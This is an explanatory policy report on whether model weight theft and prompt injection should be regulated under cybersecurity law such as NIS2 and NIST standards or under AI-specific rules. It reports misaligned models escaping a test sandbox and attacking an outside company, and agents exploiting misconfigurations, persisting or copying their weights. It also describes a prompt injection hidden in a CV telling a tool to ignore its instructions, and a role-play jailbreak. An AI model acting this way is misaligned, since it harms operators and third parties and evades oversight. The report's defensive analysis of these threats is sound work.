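# Should AI model weight security and prompt injection be regulated as cybersecurity or as AI risk?

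## Model weights, prompt injection and the two ways to regulate them

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to protect their models' weights from theft. They also have to prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text takes control of an AI system that reads mail, browses the web or runs code for a user. A new problem appeared in 2026, when AI models under test broke into an outside company's computers. Governments can treat these problems as cybersecurity and apply the laws that already oblige banks, hospitals and software makers to protect their systems, or they can treat them as risks specific to AI and write separate rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Lawmakers disagree about which is better, and much of their disagreement is over whether an AI developer's security problems differ from those of any other company.

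### Model weights, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The lawyer Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (2026) that each weight sets how much a piece of data influences the next step of a calculation. In training, the developer runs huge datasets through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

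The file is worth stealing because training costs so much and running the result costs so little. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models handle text. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for governments. A thief skips that whole expense. Besides the weights, RAND found, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, and may be able to infer the plan from the weights themselves. So the heaviest burden of protection falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose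 models. (Each law draws its own line around that group.)

Exfiltration is the security term for moving data out of an organisation without permission. With most data, the owner can limit the damage afterwards, as when a bank cancels a stolen card or a company resets a stolen password. Nobody can cancel a copy of a model, because the copy works without further contact with its developer. The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites can take such a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it and can pass it on. The developer also can't make other people install a fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes the spread of risk after a release as irreversible. RAND had already counted at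 least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked beyond recovery. Outright theft is harder to document, and the safety report identifies no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

A thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards against harm. While a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can screen what users type and what the model answers, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A stolen copy of the weights comes with none of these controls. The model will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can train it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. The thief also has no reputation or customers to lose, and so lacks a legitimate company's commercial reasons for caution.

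The best open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, trail the best closed models by less than a year, according to the safety report's estimate. Someone who steals a leading closed model's weights gains that lead, so the case for guarding closed weights depends on how much harm the lead makes possible. RAND accepts that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

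### Agents, prompt injections and jailbreaks

A model by itself turns text into more text. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act, for example by reading mail, running code or browsing. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools, which may work with little or no human oversight. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, the result goes back into the model as more text, and the model chooses again. An agent that handles someone's mail therefore takes in whatever strangers have written to that person.

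Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in text that a model reads, so that it acts against its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an AI tool to score a pile of CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's computer, has hidden a line in his CV telling the tool to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also reads the hidden line and may well obey it, because it has no firm boundary between the instructions it should follow and the material it should only assess.

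A jailbreak is an input from the model's own user that gets the model to do something its developer forbids. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the user might ask it to play a character who has no rules, then ask the character the same question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes this kind of role-play in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

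In a prompt injection a third party attacks the user, while in a jailbreak the user attacks the developer's rules. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. NIST also uses the term broadly, calling prompt injection "direct" when the instructions come from the model's main user and "indirect" when they come from someone else. For legal purposes, "prompt injection" is best reserved for the indirect kind, because a law has to specify who the victim is. The recruiter needs protection, whereas other people need protection from a user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a recipe for poison. Where the difference does not matter, "adversarial input" covers both, along with any other input crafted to make a model misbehave.

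### Three threats

Before choosing defences, security engineers write a threat model, which sets out what they are protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. NIST's *threat modeling* glossary entry describes this as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a piece of data or a whole system. The cost of defence depends largely on which attacker it is meant to stop. RAND observed that discussions of commercial security often leave out high-priority operations by foreign states, but a frontier developer has to consider them. Protection is therefore graded into security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop, and RAND's scale has five.

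Three threats matter most for the choice between cybersecurity law and AI law.

| Threat | Asset | Attacker | Route | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The developer's file of weights | Outsiders, from amateur hackers to states; insiders, such as employees | A break-in, or access that the insider already has | The developer, and anyone against whom the thief uses the model |
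| Adversarial inputs | The model's behaviour, and the data and tools within its reach | A third party (prompt injection) or the model's own user (jailbreak) | Text or other material that the model takes in | Often the user (prompt injection); people whom the forbidden output harms (jailbreak) |
| The model as intruder | Computer systems of the developer or of others | The model itself, although nobody has tampered with it | Tools and access that it received for its work, and security flaws that it finds | The developer, or an outside organisation |

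Insiders belong in the same row as outside thieves because they are after the same file, but the defences differ. An outsider must first get past the company's perimeter, while an insider already has a valid login and knows the systems. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on sabotaged models, makes this point about insiders and intellectual property theft in general. Such access makes it easier to steal weights and to poison training data. Outsiders can also use a slower method, querying a model repeatedly to try to work out its weights from the answers. NIST reports that researchers recovered one layer of commercial language models this way, which is far less than the whole file.

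The last row covers the unfamiliar threat, which CAISI describes as the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of a system, for instance by doing what its task literally says in a way nobody wanted. The standard example is now the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked an outside company, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

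In practice the rows can overlap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats human insiders and models that act on their own initiative as the two main threats from the models a developer uses in-house, and either could exfiltrate the weights. A prompt injection could also cause an agent that follows instructions to act for an outsider inside the company. So a legal regime that covers one row well but ignores another may leave a gap in both.

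### Five questions and four positions

CAISI's notice divides the security risks of agents roughly as the law does. Agents share some risks with all software, such as faulty login checks. Other risks come from the model inside the agent, such as adversarial inputs and models that misbehave unprompted. CAISI asked for public comments, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among the replies that agents bring new threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government, conclude that older cybersecurity practices alone cannot fully deal with the threats from frontier AI. Some of the paper's authors work for firms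 that sell AI security services and could profit from that conclusion, as the paper discloses. Even if the conclusion is right, a new law isn't necessarily needed, since regulators can adapt an old one.

What depends on the choice of regime becomes clearer with five questions:

1. What brings a company under the law?
2. What must it do?
3. How much security is enough?
4. What must it report?
5. Which authority supervises it?

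Cybersecurity laws mostly select companies by sector, size or product. AI laws tend to use criteria based on the model, either the computing power used to train it or what it can do. A company with forty employees and one very dangerous model could therefore seem minor under cybersecurity law but important under AI law.

Some of the measures a company must take are standard practice everywhere, such as least privilege, which gives each person and program only the access the job requires. Others exist only because of AI, such as training a model to prioritize its real instructions over text in a document that merely looks like an instruction. A general duty to manage security risks could cover both kinds. It is less clear that such a duty would require a developer to test how its model behaves when nobody is attacking it.

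A company that counts only its own losses will probably spend too little on securing its models, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle attacks by states, and they want public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. Some of the necessary work, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years. Ordinary industry practice is therefore a poor guide to how much security is enough, at least for the few models that a hostile state would go to great lengths to get.

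A reportable incident is an event that a company must by law report to an authority, and each law sets its own definition. A definition based on break-ins to the company's own network fits the theft of weights, but it fits the recruiter's tool badly because nobody broke in. It may also miss a developer whose model has broken into someone else's network. The classification can change as the facts come in. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the event mainly as a security issue and later traced it to misaligned models, which pursue their task in ways their developer did not intend.

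The choice of supervisor depends partly on who has the relevant knowledge. A cybersecurity agency understands networks and intruders, but David C has noticed that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstand prompt injection. An AI regulator may understand prompt injection but know less about networks and intruders. Nee advises lawyers and compliance staff that they can no longer treat AI and cybersecurity as separate subjects. Whichever authority becomes the supervisor will probably have to recruit from the other field.

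Four positions answer the five questions differently, although a developer could fall under more than one of them at once:

- General cybersecurity law, such as the EU's NIS2 directive for organisations in listed sectors and its Cyber Resilience Act for hardware and software products, would cover a developer because of its sector or its products, require it to manage security risks like anyone else, ask for as much protection as is proportionate, make serious security incidents reportable, and leave supervision with the authorities that do it now.
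- Extended government security standards would reach a developer mainly through its dealings with the state, give it an existing catalogue of security controls with additions for AI, fix a baseline that an assessor can check, and have it report to, and answer to, the public bodies that rely on its models.
- AI-specific duties, of the kind found in the EU AI Act and in US state laws such as Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, would apply because of the model a company develops, deal with the safety of the model as well as the security of its weights, demand more protection as the model becomes more dangerous, make dangerous behaviour by a model reportable alongside theft, and put whoever enforces the AI law in charge.
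- National security control would apply because a rival state might want the weights, bring in measures such as the vetting of staff, call for defences that can hold off a foreign intelligence service, send reports through classified channels, and give supervision to the security departments of government.

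## The view that general cybersecurity law is enough: NIS2

Model weights are data stored on servers and sent over networks, like a bank's customer records, and a thief has to reach them through the same logins, software flaws and suppliers. Supporters of relying on general cybersecurity law hold that most breaches come from ordinary failures, such as a reused password, a missed update or a contractor with more access than the work required. If a law makes companies correct these failures, it protects the weights even if it doesn't mention them.

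Supporters of this view also argue that a technology-neutral law can keep pace with AI development. Such a law requires a result, such as security that fits the risk, and lets the company choose the means. Lawmakers who write rules for a particular kind of model have to guess what the next kind will look like, and a threshold expressed in computing power may be out of date within a few years. A duty to follow the state of the art stays current without amendment. The authorities that enforce such a law also already exist, so nobody has to set up a new one and wait for it to gain experience.

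Aixia, a Swedish vendor of AI infrastructure, applies this reasoning to AI. In *NIS2 already applies*, it tells customers that "a trained model is an asset" and that the model's storage and access controls are "directly relevant under NIS2". Aixia has a commercial interest in this reading of the law, because such a duty would make customers want the kind of infrastructure it sells.

The EU's own lawmakers offer stronger support, although they were not writing about AI. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the official name of NIS2, covers cases where a sector seems to need further cybersecurity rules. The European Commission should then assess whether it can put those rules in an implementing act, a set of detailed requirements that it adopts under the existing directive, "to avoid the fragmentation of cybersecurity provisions".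 On this approach, the Commission could add detailed requirements for guarding weights to NIS2. A defender of general law therefore has to show only that regulators can complete today's rules without a separate AI regime, not that the rules are already complete.

### How NIS2 works

NIS2 is a directive, so it binds the EU's member states and applies to companies through the national laws those states pass. States had until October 2024 to pass these laws. Many, including France, missed the deadline, and in 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Easing the NIS2 Burden* that some still had no such law.

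NIS2 usually covers a company if it is at least medium-sized and belongs to a type listed in one of the directive's two annexes. According to a list by the law firm Bird & Bird (2024), Annex I contains "sectors of high criticality", such as banking and digital infrastructure. Annex II contains "other critical sectors", such as waste management and research. Under the EU's standard definitions, a company is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet total both exceed €10 million. A few types, such as the registries that run internet domains, are covered at any size.

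The directive then divides these companies into essential and important entities. A company of an Annex I type is generally essential if it is larger than medium-sized, and a company with 250 or more staff always counts as larger than medium-sized. Nearly all the rest are important entities. Both groups have the same security duties, but authorities can inspect and audit an essential entity at any time, while they act against an important one only when they have some indication that it has broken the rules.

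The central duty is in Article 21 of *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (Osborne Clarke's annotated copy, 2025), which requires companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to the network and information systems they use for their operations or services. The article lists ten minimum measures. The duty covers a company's internal operations as well as what it sells, so a developer covered by NIS2 has to protect the machines on which it trains and stores models, including models that no customer has used yet.

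Article 20 makes the management body responsible for approving and overseeing the security measures. Its members must take training and can be liable if the company breaks Article 21. If an essential entity ignores orders, national authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managerial functions. Member states must also provide for fines, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for essential entities and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important entities, whichever is higher in each case.

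### Does NIS2 cover a frontier developer?

Neither annex of NIS2 lists AI developers. The preamble mentions artificial intelligence, but as a tool that could help detect and prevent cyberattacks. A frontier developer comes under the directive only if it fits one of the listed types, and several might apply.

The most promising category is the cloud computing service, listed in Annex I. The directive defines this as a digital service that gives customers "on-demand administration" of shared computing resources that they can reach from anywhere and that expand or shrink with demand. Selling access to a model matches most of this definition. A business customer opens an account, sends text over the internet and pays for what it uses, while the developer's servers handle many customers at once and take on more work as demand rises.

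The doubtful element is on-demand administration. The Parliament and Council describe this in the preamble as a customer's ability to provide itself with computing capabilities, "such as server time or network storage", without help from the provider's staff. Someone who types a question into a chatbot does not obviously administer anything. But in the same passage they also count applications among computing resources and include software as a service, in which customers use a finished program on the provider's machines. National Cyber Security Centre Finland repeats this description in its guidance, *Digital infrastructure, digital services and ICT services*. Paid access to a model through a programming interface is probably software as a service, especially when the customer can reserve capacity or train a private version of the model, but a free consumer chatbot is a harder case.

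An AI developer is less likely to qualify as a data centre service provider. The directive covers companies that house and run computing equipment for others, but its preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer that builds a computing cluster to train its own models therefore does not come under NIS2 on that ground. If it rents space in another company's data centre, that company has duties under the directive, but those duties concern its own systems and do not bind the developer.

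NIS2's definition of a research organisation fits some AI developers well. It covers entities whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development with a view to commercial use of the results, and it excludes educational institutions. A lab that has spent two years on a powerful model and has not sold anything yet could qualify. Once the lab earns most of its money from customers, its primary goal is easier to dispute, though by then the cloud definition may apply. Research is in Annex II, so a lab that qualifies only as a research organisation is ordinarily an important entity, whatever its size. Some developers also send engineers to install and run AI systems for business customers, which could make them managed service providers, another listed type.

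NIS2 can apply to developers based outside the EU. *The European NIS-2 Directive* (2024), a guide from the US law firm Orrick, gives the example of a US social media provider whose European users share pictures. The directive covers that provider, but not a Chinese manufacturer that sells cars to European customers, because selling cars isn't a service. By the same reasoning, it would cover a US developer that sells access to a model on its own servers, if model access is a cloud service. A developer that only supplies a copy of the weights for customers to run themselves looks more like the car manufacturer, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with products, fits it more naturally.

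A cloud provider with offices in the EU falls under the jurisdiction of the member state where it has its main establishment, which is in principle where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. A provider with no establishment in the EU has to appoint a representative there, whom the authorities can contact instead. Corporate structure may still cause problems, because the duties apply to a particular legal person. An Irish subsidiary could sell access to a model while its US parent holds the weights. The subsidiary would have to consider the parent's security as it would any supplier's, but it is less clear that a European authority could order the parent to make changes.

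### A 600-person lab in Paris

Suppose a lab in Paris has 600 employees and an annual turnover of €120 million, almost all of it from selling access to its model. It keeps the weights on servers rented from a large cloud company. If paid model access is a cloud computing service, the lab falls under Annex I, and because it has more than 250 staff, it is an essential entity. If a court decided that it was only a research organisation, it would be an important entity. Either way, it must take the Article 21 measures under whatever French law implements the directive.

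| Article 21 measure | What it requires for the weights | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis and security policies | The lab must assess who might steal the weights and how | Whether to plan for foreign intelligence services |
| Incident handling | Staff must be able to notice someone copying the file and stop it | How to limit the harm once a copy is outside |
| Business continuity, including backups | Spare copies protect the lab against fire or ransomware | Theft, which each extra copy makes easier |
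| Supply chain security | The lab must examine the cloud company that holds the weights | How far down the chain to look, for example to chip makers |
| Secure acquisition, development and maintenance | The lab must repair flaws in the software that trains and runs the model | Any cap on how much data can leave the servers |
| Checks on whether the measures work | The lab might hire outsiders to attempt a theft | How capable those outsiders have to be |
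| Basic cyber hygiene and training | Updates and sound passwords close the easiest routes | Anything particular to weights |
| Cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption | A stolen disk is useless without the key | Protection while the model runs, when the weights are normally decrypted |
| Staff security, access control and asset management | The lab must know where each copy is and restrict who can read it | How few people should have access |
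| Multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate | A stolen password alone does not open the store | Misuse by someone with valid access |

Access control and asset management protect the weights most, because they address how many copies exist and how many people can reach them. They also apply to insiders, whom a stronger perimeter would not stop. Supply chain security matters almost as much, since the weights are stored on another company's machines. Cyber hygiene and business continuity also apply to the lab but require nothing specific to weights.

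The lab's classification affects how detailed its duties are. In October 2024 the Commission adopted the technical requirements that Article 21 obliged it to set for cloud providers and several other digital businesses. They include sorting assets by sensitivity and checking employees' backgrounds where their jobs call for it. The lab would have to comply with these requirements if it were classified as a cloud provider, but as a research organisation it would be subject only to the general wording of Article 21 and whatever France added.

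Some failures would plainly break the law. If all 600 employees could download the weights with a single password, an inspector could object without knowing anything about AI. It is much harder to say whether the lab has broken the law if it follows good commercial practice and a foreign intelligence service steals the weights anyway. The lab could argue that it took appropriate measures at a reasonable cost, and nothing in the ten items clearly contradicts that.

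The fine would not do much to change the lab's incentives either. Two percent of its turnover is €2.4 million, so French law must set the maximum fine at €10 million or more. The cost of training gives the lab a far stronger incentive to protect the file, but that incentive reflects only the lab's own loss. A fine of this size adds little incentive to prevent the harm a thief might do to other people with the model, although the personal liability of managers may have more effect.

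### Size, sector and what the model can do

The main objection to relying on NIS2 is that its duties depend on an organisation's sector and size, while the danger from stolen weights depends on what the model can do. Two labs in Paris with the same staff and turnover would fall into the same NIS2 category even if one sold a model that translates contracts and the other sold a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

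Defenders of the directive can reply that the category only determines who supervises the lab and how closely. Under Article 21, the lab's security measures must be proportionate to its exposure to risk, its size, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, "including their societal and economic impact". The theft of weights counts as an incident because the term includes any event that compromises the confidentiality of stored data. Such a theft would harm society far more if the model can break into computers, so the second lab must have stronger security than the first, and stronger still when it trains a more capable successor.

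This reply is a sound reading of the text, and it defeats the claim that NIS2 ignores capability altogether. It is less certain that the rule would work in practice. Article 21 describes the purpose of the measures as limiting the impact of incidents on the recipients of a company's services and "on other services", but the likely victims of a stolen model are often neither. The article also requires companies to consider the cost of implementation, and it has no scale linking the level of danger to the level of protection. The lab makes the first judgement about how much protection is needed. To overrule it, an authority would need to know what the model can do, and none of the ten measures expressly requires the lab to test that. The EU AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties based on a model's capabilities.

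Proportionality also can't help with a company that is outside the directive. A start-up with forty employees, plenty of investors' money and no sales yet counts as small because its turnover is below €10 million, unless it belongs to a larger group. The size test includes the figures of partner and linked enterprises, which the law firm Hogan Lovells warns companies easily overlook. Member states can bring in smaller companies of a listed type, but most of the grounds for doing so concern the disruption of a service. Theft of weights doesn't disrupt the service, because the lab still has its copy. One remaining ground, a company's specific importance at national or regional level for its type of service, might fit a frontier developer, but a government would have to choose to use it.

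The sector list also weakens the argument that technology-neutral law does not age. The scope of the 2016 directive had to change after only six years, when NIS2 replaced it. The Parliament and Council gave as one reason that the older law's division between essential operators and digital service providers had become obsolete. General duties such as risk analysis and access control have lasted much better. A defender of NIS2 could accept this and propose adding frontier developers to Annex I. That would settle the doubts about cloud services and research organisations, but lawmakers would then need to define a frontier developer, probably by computing power or capability, which would be as difficult as it is in an AI law.

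### The proposed amendments

Two sets of amendments to NIS2 were before the EU's institutions in 2026. One, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would have companies report incidents under several laws through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The member states announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want a national entry point in each country instead, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament had to wait until it agreed its own position.

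The other set is in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of a January 2026 cybersecurity package. It would extend the directive to providers of digital identity wallets and operators of undersea data cables, among others, but it contains no new category for AI developers. Morrison Foerster concluded that the proposal would not materially change the core risk-management duties. The legislative tracker BILL, in *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*, listed the proposal as awaiting the Parliament's first-reading position, with the last activity on June 9, 2026.

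The proposal would still move the Paris lab from the essential category to the important one. The Commission wants to create a class of "small mid-cap" companies, which under its 2025 definition have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Companies of this size in Annex I sectors would generally be classed as important. The lab, with 600 staff and €120 million in turnover, would therefore receive lighter supervision, however capable its model was. The maximum fine it could face would be at least €7 million, down from at least €10 million.

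The proposal would also limit what France could do about it. At present, member states can set stricter security rules than the directive. Under the Commission's text, they could not add technical requirements for companies that an implementing act already covers, including cloud providers. If France wanted to cap the amount of data that can leave the servers holding a model's weights, it would have to persuade the Commission to add this to the EU rules. A single set of requirements would suit developers and let the Commission deal with weights across the whole EU, but until it did so, no member state could fill the gap through its own Article 21 requirements for cloud providers. If the lab obtained a security certificate, authorities also could not impose further security audits on the matters the certificate covers.

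The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, took a similar route with its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons gave it a second reading in January 2026. It builds on 2018 UK regulations that implemented NIS2's predecessor and already covered cloud services. As introduced, the bill extended those regulations to managed service providers and data centres, allowed regulators to designate critical suppliers, and set maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Like NIS2, it had no category for AI developers. But it did cover data centres that a company runs solely for its own use, if their capacity is at least 10 megawatts. A developer that trained its models in its own British data centre of that size could therefore come under the UK regime as the data centre's operator, whereas NIS2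 would exempt it.

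## The view that government security standards should be extended to AI

Article 21 of NIS2 requires the Paris lab to take appropriate measures, but the lab has to work out what those are. Governments set far more exact requirements for their own computer systems. They keep long catalogues of security controls, each specific enough for an assessor to check whether a system has it. Supporters of extending these standards to AI would add the controls that AI needs and require any developer that sells to the state to meet the expanded standards.

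Their best argument, as with NIS2, is that the institutions already exist. In the United States, NIST writes the controls, accredited firms test whether suppliers have them, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises on threats. Much of what a new AI regulator wrote about passwords, logs and software updates would repeat or contradict NIST's controls. In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA applies the same reasoning to testing. It argues that because AI systems are a type of software, methods for testing them must be part of the established discipline of software testing.

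Governments can also act without passing a new law, by putting security conditions in their contracts with AI developers. Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly misstates its compliance with such conditions to obtain payment can owe three times the government's losses.

### How a US federal security mandate works

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes each US agency responsible for securing its information systems, including those that contractors run for it. The agency takes its controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand entries in 20 families, such as access control and incident response. Many entries have blanks for the agency to fill in, for instance the number of days after which it disables an unused account.

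The agency rates each system low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach would do. The starting set has 149 controls for a low rating, 287 for a moderate rating and 370 for a high rating. Staff or contractors put the controls in place, an assessor tests them, and a senior official reads the results and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official signs an authorisation to operate. The system can't go into service without that authorisation, and the official can withdraw it later. Under a related programme, FedRAMP, a cloud company goes through one independent assessment and can offer the results to every agency.

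Contract clauses extend security duties to the suppliers' own networks. The Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), already require contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information to meet the requirements on a shorter NIST list and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. To check compliance, the Pentagon has added the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which contractors either assess themselves or undergo an outside assessment, depending on how sensitive the information is. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC For AI?* (2026) that the programme became final in the autumn of 2025 and should eventually apply to the entire defence industry.

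The paperwork that government security standards require takes time. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered the armed services' chief information officers to set up an expedited review for products that need an authorisation to operate, as AFCEA, an association for military communications and technology, reported.

### How an overlay adapts the catalogue

An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of technology. It adds some controls, drops others, fills in some of the blanks, and explains how each remaining control works in the new setting. NIST has already written one for industrial control systems. An office computer can lock out a user after several wrong passwords, but a lockout could be dangerous if it kept an operator from shutting a valve. The overlay therefore has to allow another way of achieving the same aim.

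NIST announced the same exercise for AI in August 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned overlays, for assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlays are meant to protect specific components, including training data and model weights. (The project's title contained "Securing AI Systems" until October 20, 2026. A September 29 executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so official titles now use the new term for ordinary AI systems too.) On an earlier version of the project page, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), the agency also proposed mapping the old controls to its newer advice for developers on secure development and preventing misuse. Developers could then see which of their existing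 practices already count.

Progress has been slow. Besides the concept paper, NIST has published one annotated outline, in January 2026, for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, such as a program that flags suspicious payments. NIST (2026) plans to develop the outline into two reports. The project page, last updated in October 2026, listed no draft overlay for agents or for developers, the two that a frontier developer would need most.

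The Cyber AI Profile, a separate NIST project, is less detailed. It builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of results that an organisation should achieve, such as keeping permissions to a minimum, without prescribing how. A profile picks out the results that matter most for one sector or technology. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote the preliminary draft, and NIST took comments on it from December 16, 2025 to January 30, 2026. The draft covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. Only the part on securing components bears directly on stolen weights and hijacked agents. NIST held three working sessions in April and May 2026 and still lists the project, which it now calls the *Cyber SI Profile*, as "Reviewing Comments".

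### Least privilege for an agent

Least privilege, a long-established security control, covers AI agents without amendment. NIST's catalogue applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", and an agent is such a process. The hard part is deciding what access the agent's job requires.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to answer letters from claimants. A clerk in the same job might have access to every file in the region, because nobody knows whose letter will come next and the office trusts the clerk not to browse. An agent with that access could disclose every file if one letter contained a hidden instruction. The office can therefore restrict the agent much more than the clerk, using software that opens only the file matching the letter and closes it after the reply. The software also lets the agent draft a reply but not send it, and prevents it from changing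 payments or using the internet. A malicious letter could still corrupt the reply to it, but could do little else.

This works because the task is narrow. If the office asks an agent to find out why its website is slow, nobody can list in advance which systems the agent will need to examine, because it chooses its own steps. The agent will fail if it has too little access, but if the office grants access generously, the control no longer protects much.

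A permission also restrains an agent less reliably than it restrains a clerk. Most clerks without a key to the archive stay out of it, but in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA advise developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A list of permissions therefore limits an agent only as far as the software enforces it. An assessor who checks only that the list exists and that a manager reviews it every year learns little about what the agent can reach.

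### What Congress requires of the Pentagon and its suppliers

The US Congress has written this position into law, but only for AI that the Department of Defense acquires. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that took effect on December 18, 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for that AI. As far as possible, the framework must draw on NIST's existing publications and extend existing programmes such as CMMC. Extra requirements for the most capable systems should suit all of the department's software where feasible, with AI-specific components where necessary. Congress put the section under cybersecurity, although the same title of the act has a separate part for AI, as shown in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization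 Act* (2026).

Section 1513 covers model weights, along with source code, training data and details of the methods behind a model. The framework must address theft and unintended exposure, and protection must increase with the danger to national security if someone steals the system or tampers with it. The strictest requirements, for the models that attackers want most, should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks that handle intelligence and military command. Developers subject to those requirements would therefore have to plan for foreign intelligence services, whereas NIS2 leaves open whether a developer must do so.

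The provisions on insiders and tampering are less clear. Congress listed the risks posed "to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", meaning the department's own staff. The framework would cover an engineer at an AI company who can copy the weights only if its drafters chose to include such people. The section does not define "adversarial tampering", so it is also unclear whether a hidden instruction in an email would count. The section does name data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, as a supply chain risk.

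None of this binds suppliers yet. The Secretary must first write the framework and then change DFARS, or take similar action, so that companies which develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department have to follow it. He must also weigh the security benefit against the harm of slowing AI development. Congress set no deadline for either step. It required a status update to the congressional defence committees by June 16, 2026, but section 1513 does not oblige the department to publish it, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the work has got. A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), called for a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report on threats and defences by August 31, 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's text for the following year's act proposes a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

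Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 act and took years to finalise, and that many contractors were still unprepared when it arrived. If the AI framework takes as long, its clauses will appear in contracts around the end of 2031.

### The October 2026 guidance to frontier developers

Agencies move faster when they only give advice. NIST, NSA and CISA issued their *Key Practices* in October 2026, after models from several leading companies had escaped from test environments that summer. The ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

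The technical recommendations mostly take a familiar security measure and turn it on the developer's own model:

| Recommendation | Familiar purpose | What changes with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network access only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway | Keeping intruders out and stolen data in | The unwanted traffic may start with the model under test |
| Use infrastructure once and then discard it; limit messages between agents | Starting from a clean machine | Agents might otherwise coordinate without permission |
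| Find and restrict the places where an agent could persist | Removing malware that survives a restart | The agent might copy its model's weights or run where nobody monitors it |
| Test the controls before use | Hiring people to attempt a break-in | AI systems can attempt it too, but only where a stray action could not harm critical systems |
| Build the means to stop activity quickly | Cutting off an intruder | The developer has to stop a system that it started itself |
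| State the task, its limits and the rules of engagement | Rules of conduct for staff and testers | The instruction goes to the model, which may not follow it |

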